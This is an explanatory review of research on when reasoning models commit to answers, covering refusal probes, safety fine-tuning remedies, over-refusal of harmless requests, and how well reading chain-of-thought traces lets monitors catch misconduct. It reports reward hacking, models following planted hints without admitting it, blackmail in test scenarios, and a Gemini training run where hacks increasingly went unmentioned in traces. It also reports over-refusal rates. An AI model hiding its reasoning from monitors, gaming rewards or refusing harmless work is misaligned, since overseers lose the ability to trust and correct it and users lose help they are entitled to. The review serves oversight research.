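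### Noticing harm without refusing

A probe might also detect that a model has recognised a request as harmful, which is different from deciding to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes an experiment that put a medical model's internal state into words as it read and answered unsafe requests. For 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused, a safety concern appeared while it was reading. Refusal language appeared for only five at that stage, but for all 14 by the time the model was answering. In six other cases, the same kinds of concern appeared and the model complied anyway. The sample is very small, but it shows why an early sign of concern is weak evidence that the model has decided to refuse.

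In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a late shift away from refusal that doesn't fit a simple account of early commitment. They used a probe to give each token of a reasoning trace a refusal score. In several models with poor safety records, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the reply. Models with better records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short in two of the models with poor records, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

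Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from replies in ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subjects instead of refusal. In that case, the high score would show only that the model still recognised the harm. Training the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would separate recognition from refusal.

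*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp drop in the refusal signal much earlier, at the first token of the trace, in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study compared each distilled model with a chat model from the same family. The two had fairly similar refusal signals while reading a harmful request, but the distilled model's signal fell as soon as it began to write. Most of its traces opened with "Okay" or "Alright", even those that ended in refusal.

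Replacing that opening with a single safety-related token reduced harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 37% to 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter one. These effects are large for one token and agree with the opening-sentence experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues. The start of the trace can therefore influence the decision, but these results don't show that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

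### Safety remedies and over-refusal

Yang and colleagues also used XSTest to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, starting the trace with a longer safety phrase cut harmful compliance to about 11% but raised the XSTest error rate from 5% to 22%. Training the model to begin with such a phrase cut harmful compliance to 3% but raised the error rate to 75%. The increase was smaller for Qwen3-8B, where adding the phrase without training raised the error rate from 2% to 6%.

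Ri and colleagues tested nine remedies on their four models, and none reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. The table shows three of them. SafePath adds a safety phrase to the start of the trace, STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, and RAPO rewards safety reasoning in proportion to the risk. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, followed by the share of harmless ones it refused.

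| Model | No remedy | SafePath | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% / 6% | 68% / 14% | 41% / 46% | 35% / 35% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71% / 21% | 31% / 49% | 39% / 50% | 18% / 50% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47% / 39% | 32% / 72% | 36% / 45% | 55% / 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% / 45% | 23% / 49% | 72% / 15% | 44% / 68% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly shift refusals between harmful and harmless requests instead of improving the model's judgement. For gpt-oss-20b, this seems right, if anything too favourable to the remedies. STAR-1 made the model much more willing to answer both kinds of request, perhaps because the new examples displaced some of OpenAI's safety training. RAPO made it worse on both.

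For Qwen3-8B, though, judgement seems to have improved somewhat, and greater caution doesn't seem to explain the whole change. Suppose the model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. The original error rates then fix the distance between the curves. If the model had only become more cautious, until it refused 35% of harmless requests, it would have refused about 52% of harmful ones. After RAPO it refused 65%. The same calculation for Olmo gives 60%, compared with the 82% it refused. The bell curves are a simplifying assumption, and a user might still find a model useless if it refuses a third or half of these harmless requests.

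Even where judgement improved, the traces didn't become more deliberative by Ri and colleagues' measure. The three remedies that add text while the model is reasoning are meant to make it reconsider, but they reduced the number of written changes of stance by 61% to 95% in Olmo and Phi. A trace that opens with a warning tends to continue in the same direction. The reduction isn't necessarily a loss, since most of the original changes had no detectable effect.

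Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, train a model to decide whether to refuse a request before it reasons. They found that several distilled models were much safer with reasoning switched off. They therefore trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model, such as the same model without reasoning, and used its predictions to shape the reasoning model's activations before the reasoning trace begins. The trained model refuses harmful requests immediately and reasons only about the rest.

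Across six models, the rate of harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 26–67% to 3–7%, with little loss on mathematics and science questions. This method is meant to make the model commit early, so it depends heavily on the model's first judgement being right. A low rate of harmful compliance isn't enough to show that the first judgement is right, because a model that refused every request would score zero.

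These rates also depend on how researchers count. Without any remedy, Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance on StrongREJECT was about 6% in Yang and colleagues' tests, 26% in Chen and colleagues' and 30% in Ri and colleagues', so comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies a distilled version of deliberative alignment. Larger reasoning models wrote traces with the safety rules in view, and the researchers used these to train six smaller models with up to 14 billion parameters. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe replies, often after doing such reasoning. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply got a safe one more than half the time, so for those requests the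 prompt alone had not determined whether the reply would be safe.

They then chose the one of the eight replies whose internal representation was least like that of the model before safety training. This cut harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test, while picking at random made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the unsafe replies to behaviour retained from the original model. That is plausible, but a refusal with safety reasoning would probably differ from the original model's output anyway, so the method may simply favour refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang measured the effect on mathematics and exam questions, where scores fell by about 8% and 11%, but those questions don't test over-refusal. Like the voting methods described earlier, this method selects among traces and doesn't make any one trace more deliberative.

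### Clear requests and borderline ones

Ri and colleagues point out that a model doesn't need to deliberate over a request that is obviously harmful or obviously fine. Their results for the untreated models show how much the type of request matters. AdvBench contains direct harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains disguised ones, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests chosen because they tend to trigger refusals.

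| Model | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 86% | 1% | 6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 3% | 68% | 4% | 24% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 4% | 48% | 11% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 23% | 8% | 58% |

On direct requests, an early decision would usually be right, and further reasoning could do little except confirm or reverse it. On the harder sets, the models make many mistakes that better reasoning might correct. Ri and colleagues used mainly hard requests for their main tests, so easy requests can't account for their finding that reasoning rarely helps.

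However, early commitment can be unsafe even when a request is clear. The distilled model's opening sentence determined whether it answered or refused, though the request was plainly harmful. The model was uncertain about a request that wasn't ambiguous, and its early decision was bad because it was arbitrary. Early commitment is harmless only if the model reliably makes the right decision.

Deliberation matters most when the decision depends on something the model has to work out. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a message with a simple letter-substitution cipher. The o1 model decodes it in its trace, finds a request for help avoiding the police, checks the policy and refuses. A model could refuse every encoded message without decoding it and would be right here, but it would also refuse harmless puzzles.

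The cleaning-products question also depends on a detail of the rule. A good test would use pairs of requests that share the same alarming words but differ in one fact that makes an exception apply, which the model could discover only by reasoning. If its decisions changed with that fact when it could reason first, but not when it had to reply immediately, the reasoning would be serving its intended purpose in deliberative alignment.

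### Learning the reasons for a rule

Reasoning about rules could also improve decisions through training, even if the model later decides at the first token. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means such as blackmail. It did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the model behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

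The model had learned more from the reasons than from the actions alone. The researchers got a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. They finished preparing that set by rewriting each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues switched off extended thinking in these training examples, and the reasons appeared in the reply itself, so this isn't direct evidence about reasoning traces. It also doesn't show that the trained model decides early, since the model still weighed its options in writing in the test example they quote. Making it act without writing anything first would show how much of the improvement is present before it reasons. If most of it is, training on reasons could make models safer even though their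 later traces change few decisions.

A model whose judgement is fixed in advance would still struggle with situations its training didn't cover. OpenAI is relying more on judgement in such situations. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to act well where their instructions don't cover a case. These values can conflict, and recalling one doesn't settle what to do, so a model has more to work out than when a single rule applies.

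The choice of examples matters. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model could get such examples right without weighing competing considerations, so training on them would do little to make it keep considering other answers.

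## What early commitment means for oversight by reading the reasoning

Developers who teach a model the reasons for a rule still need to know how it behaves in use. To find out, they can have a monitor, either a person or another model, read its reasoning traces. Early commitment seems to threaten this oversight, because whatever a model writes after settling on an answer might only justify it.

### Why hard tasks leave written evidence

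Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model must put some of its reasoning into words to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers in order. A later layer can send a result back to an earlier one only through a written token, which the model then processes from the first layer up. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text.

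Korbak and colleagues conclude that, on hard enough tasks, current models have to use their written reasoning as working memory, and that people can usually follow it. They distinguish this need from a propensity to think out loud, which a model may show on tasks it could do without writing anything. Needing to write the reasoning out doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it, but models learn from human writing and mostly use words in their ordinary senses.

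Models have already revealed misconduct in their traces, writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that reading an agent's trace can reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task properly, far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini this way, which is encouraging for the oversight of models more capable than their monitors.

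### Whether early commitment defeats the argument

Even when a model commits to an answer early, the text it writes afterward may still help produce its final answer, and reading that text may reveal something about why the model gave that answer.

The first part holds better when commitment is measured by forced answering than by resampling, because resampling can show that an answer is predictable before the model has done the work that produces it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a logical expression that a model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace. No step changes the probability of the right answer, but the model may need every step to reach it.

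Du and colleagues don't always keep to this distinction. With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely at every point to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that thinking helps by "ensuring more problems are effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated those chances by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a high chance at the start may mean only that the reasoning reliably reaches the correct answer.

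The second part of the challenge is based on a confusion between causing an answer and explaining it. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours B, and the model answers B because of the note. The model's reasoning trace could take any of four forms.

| | The trace reveals the note's role | The trace omits the note |
|---|---|---|
| The text affects the answer | The model's working points to A. It then writes that the professor is probably right, and this sentence switches the answer to B. | The note leads the model to pick a formula that gives B. The formula settles the answer, and the trace never mentions the professor. |
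| The text has no effect on the answer | The answer is B once the model has read the note. The trace reports that the model is relying on the professor. | The answer is B once the model has read the note. The trace gives a textbook argument for B. |

A monitor looking for undue influence needs a trace from the left-hand column. Early commitment moves traces from the top row to the bottom one, where an honest explanation after the fact is still useful. The top right-hand case is in some ways the most misleading, because a reviewer who deleted the formula and saw the answer change would have shown that the reasoning mattered, and might stop looking for the professor's influence.

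Macar and colleagues removed a professor's hint from a question but kept part of a reasoning trace that had followed the hint without mentioning it. The model still tended towards the professor's option, so the remaining text carried the hint's influence.

Du and colleagues provide evidence for the bottom row. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge 100 everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue that suggested an answer. The model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. At least one step durably changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in 58% of traces without the cue, but in only 15% of traces with it. In the other 85% of cued traces, even a sentence that openly mentioned the cue had no such effect, though it could still be a true account of why the model chose its answer.

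This result may not generalise. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, made a similar measurement with gpt-oss-20b on the same collection of disputes. They found a consequential step in 15% of traces without a cue and 24% with one. These estimates are uncertain enough that the cue may have had no effect, but they show no sign of the sharp drop seen in the smaller model.

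Early commitment weakens the argument from necessity. If a model can settle on an answer without writing, it need not write down the reason for its choice, and the monitor has to rely on the model's propensity to mention it. How much this matters depends on what the model has settled. A coding agent might decide at once to sabotage a program and still need a long trace to work out how. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require such planning. But they acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that even on a hard task a trace can contain only harmless-looking reasoning.

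### How often traces mention what swayed the answer

Anwar and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025), among other papers, for the finding that access to traces substantially improves monitoring. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the OpenAI paper also found significant variation between model families. Young's study compares what models write in their traces with what they tell the user.

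The study tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions. Each question came with a misleading hint of one of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly stolen answer key. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. A program then searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
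|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone reading the traces would have found the hint in 88% of these cases, compared with about a third for someone reading only the answers. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace that the answer was A, then mentioned that the answer key gave C and chose C. Its visible answer contained only the letter C, with no mention of the answer key.

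The 55.4% figure is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. In most cases from the models with the largest gaps, the answer was only a letter, so it left out all the reasoning as well as the hint. The rate of mentioning the hint only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, probably in part because some models write longer answers than others. A few cases are more troubling. In one, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for the correct option, but its answer gave a physiological explanation for the wrong one that wasn't in the trace.

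The 88% may be too high because the search terms include "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up in a long trace for other reasons. The search also misses paraphrases, which is why Young describes it as conservative. Mentioning the professor's view is also different from admitting its influence. A trace might contain the professor's view and a promise to ignore it, followed by a biased argument for the same option.

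The 11.8%, by contrast, could be too high, because Young counts a model as influenced whenever it picks the hinted wrong option, even if it would have picked that option anyway. If the models would have got 30% of the questions wrong without hints, and spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options, 10% of all responses would match the hint by coincidence. That would be a third of the cases Young counted, more than enough to account for every case in which neither text mentioned the hint.

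Such rates also vary widely between studies. Far fewer traces acknowledged a hint in Gai and colleagues' tests, and Young cites a companion study in which classifying traces differently changed the measured rate by up to 30 points.

### Complete reasoning and the actual reason

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate each reasoning trace for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the output. Traces from several leading models received high ratings on difficult tests.

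High scores are reassuring about the working a model writes out, but they don't rule out the bottom right-hand case in the table. A complete textbook argument for B would get full marks for legibility and coverage even if the model chose B because of the professor. Emmons and colleagues present the ratings as a measure of monitorability under ordinary conditions, for use alongside tougher tests.

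Anwar and colleagues used the same kind of rating to measure what readers lose when a model writes less, which matters here because text written after the commitment point is an obvious place to save compute. They trained gpt-oss-120b to shorten its traces while keeping its answers correct. On GPQA Diamond, the average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, and the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Most of the removed text seems to have been unnecessary for both the reader and the model, although the ratings can't show whether any of it revealed something that influenced the answer.

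### Training traces to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues then tried to make traces more useful to a monitor without specifying what the monitor would look for. For each question, the model writes several traces, each with its own reply. The training compares the probability of a reply after its own trace with its average probability over all the traces for that question:

score = (1/length) × ln(P(reply given its own trace) / average P(reply given each trace)).

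Suppose there are two traces, and a reply has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the score before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the reply is equally likely after both traces, the score is zero, because knowing which trace the model wrote doesn't help predict the reply.

The average of this score estimates the mutual information between trace and reply, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the reply beyond what the question already reveals. Early commitment limits what a monitor can learn from the trace, because the trace can't remove more uncertainty than the question leaves. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, the entropy of that decision is 0.08 bits, so the trace can supply at most 0.08 bits on average about whether it will refuse. The trace may still help a monitor that doesn't know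 how the model usually responds, and it may reveal the reason for the refusal.

The researchers applied the training to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on three sets of harmful requests. They used a text monitor and a probe separately to predict from an unfinished trace whether the reply would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

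| Requests | Text monitor, before | Text monitor, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Predictions improved on every test, and training the model only to write longer traces didn't have this effect. Yet the traces had no more measurable influence on the replies than before. Instead, fewer unfinished traces contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then didn't carry out. Better prediction without more measurable influence is what we would expect from separating the rows and columns of the first table.

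Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) reach a similar conclusion about ordinary reinforcement learning. They find that monitorability sometimes improves early in training, depending on the data. They attribute the gains mainly to a narrower spread of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger dependence on the trace. Narrowing can therefore make a model easier to monitor, at least by their measure, even while leaving less of the answer to be determined by the trace.

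### The Gemini 4 Argon episode

Traces can also become less informative when training puts direct pressure on what a model writes in them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives an example from an existing small training run, which Google analysed to estimate the effect of such pressure. The run wasn't part of any production model.

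Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop.

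If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned at all in the trace fell from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor reading the trace could still have caught most of the hacks, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

This is a separate threat from early commitment. Among the four cases, the pressure pushed traces from the left-hand column to the right, whichever row they were in. A model trained this way could leave its solution open until the last line and still not mention the shortcut, so getting it to deliberate for longer won't restore the missing mentions. Early commitment can arise even when training rewards only the final answer and puts no pressure on the wording, which means that keeping such pressure off the trace won't prevent it.

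However, a badly designed remedy for early commitment could create the second problem. If developers rewarded traces for containing doubts or alternatives, a model could learn to write them even after it had settled on an answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly rewarding a particular style of reasoning may make traces less faithful. Gai and colleagues' confidence shaping carries less of this risk because it scores forced answers instead of the trace's wording, though it still influences what the model writes.

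### What a reviewer can conclude

Visible deliberation shows which considerations a model put into words, but not whether the answer was still open at the time. A probe of the model's activations can sometimes detect the answer long before a text monitor can, and models can write deliberation about safety that doesn't affect the answer. Reviewers should still take a stated intention to cheat seriously, even if the model had already settled on cheating when it wrote the sentence. Some of these statements will be false alarms, because models also write plans they don't carry out.

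How reassuring a trace with no mention of hacking is depends on the silent rate, the share of hacks that the model leaves out of its reasoning. Suppose that one solution in ten is a hack and that honest solutions never mention hacking. With the 11.2% silent rate from the start of Google's run, a clean trace lowers the chance that the solution is a hack from 10% to 1.2%. With the later rate of 36.4%, it lowers the chance to 3.9%. The clean trace is evidence of honesty in both cases, but a reviewer who doesn't know the silent rate can't tell how strong that evidence is. Korbak and colleagues caution that, where a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety.

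A trace with almost no deliberation may mean that the question was easy. But if the model normally can't do the task without extended working, a correct answer after two lines deserves a closer look, because the model may have memorised the solution or found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have. A short trace will become weaker evidence of this as models become able to do more without writing. Anwar and colleagues think this trend already casts doubt on the future of trace monitoring.

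An expressed doubt is best treated as a reason to check something. In one geometry problem studied by Du and colleagues, the model looked for a mistake twice. The first check, of the problem's set-up, had no effect on the probability of its eventual answer. The second, of a point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues think a reader couldn't tell from the text alone which of the two sentences expressing doubt mattered more. This slightly underestimates readers, since the second sentence named a specific place to look, but their larger test supports their view.

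One study trained language models to identify which steps in a response changed the probability of a final answer. The responses were Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to mathematics problems, written with thinking mode off, and only 1.8% of the steps changed that probability. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps the trained models ranked highest had changed it, about as many as the noise in the estimates would allow. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% had. A reviewer who credits a particular moment of insight in a successful trace will probably often be mistaken.

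### What other methods add and cost

Forced answering takes the least compute of any check on whether a model could already give its answer, because each test needs only a few extra tokens. It requires inserting text into the trace, which outside researchers usually can't do with closed models. An interrupted model may also give an answer it would soon have dropped.

Resampling gives better evidence of whether a passage changed the likely outcome, but the compute required rises quickly. Du and colleagues drew 50 continuations from every step, and their thinking-mode traces ran to hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand. For a trace with 500 steps and 10,000 tokens, that would mean 25,000 continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or 125 million tokens in total. Testing only ten points would reduce this to about 2.5 million. Boppana and colleagues note that even simple analyses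 can take too much compute for the largest models, so resampling suits investigating a few important cases better than routine monitoring.

Once trained, probes take very little compute to run. They need access to the model's activations and labelled examples of what they should detect, and they may not work on unfamiliar material. On the harmful requests above, the probe was 4 to 8 points more accurate than the text monitor before the special training, a useful but modest advantage. Boppana and colleagues compare a text monitor to a cooperative listener whose speaker isn't necessarily cooperating. A probe doesn't depend on the model writing out the relevant information, so each method can catch some cases the other misses.

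All three methods mainly show what the answer will be and when it settles. To find out why the model chose it, a reviewer can change the suspected cause. In the professor example, the reviewer could run the question 50 times with the note and 50 times without it, which would take a million tokens at 10,000 tokens per response. This would reveal the note's influence even if no trace mentioned the professor. But the reviewer has to suspect the note first, and reading the traces is one of the few ways to discover an influence that nobody thought to test.
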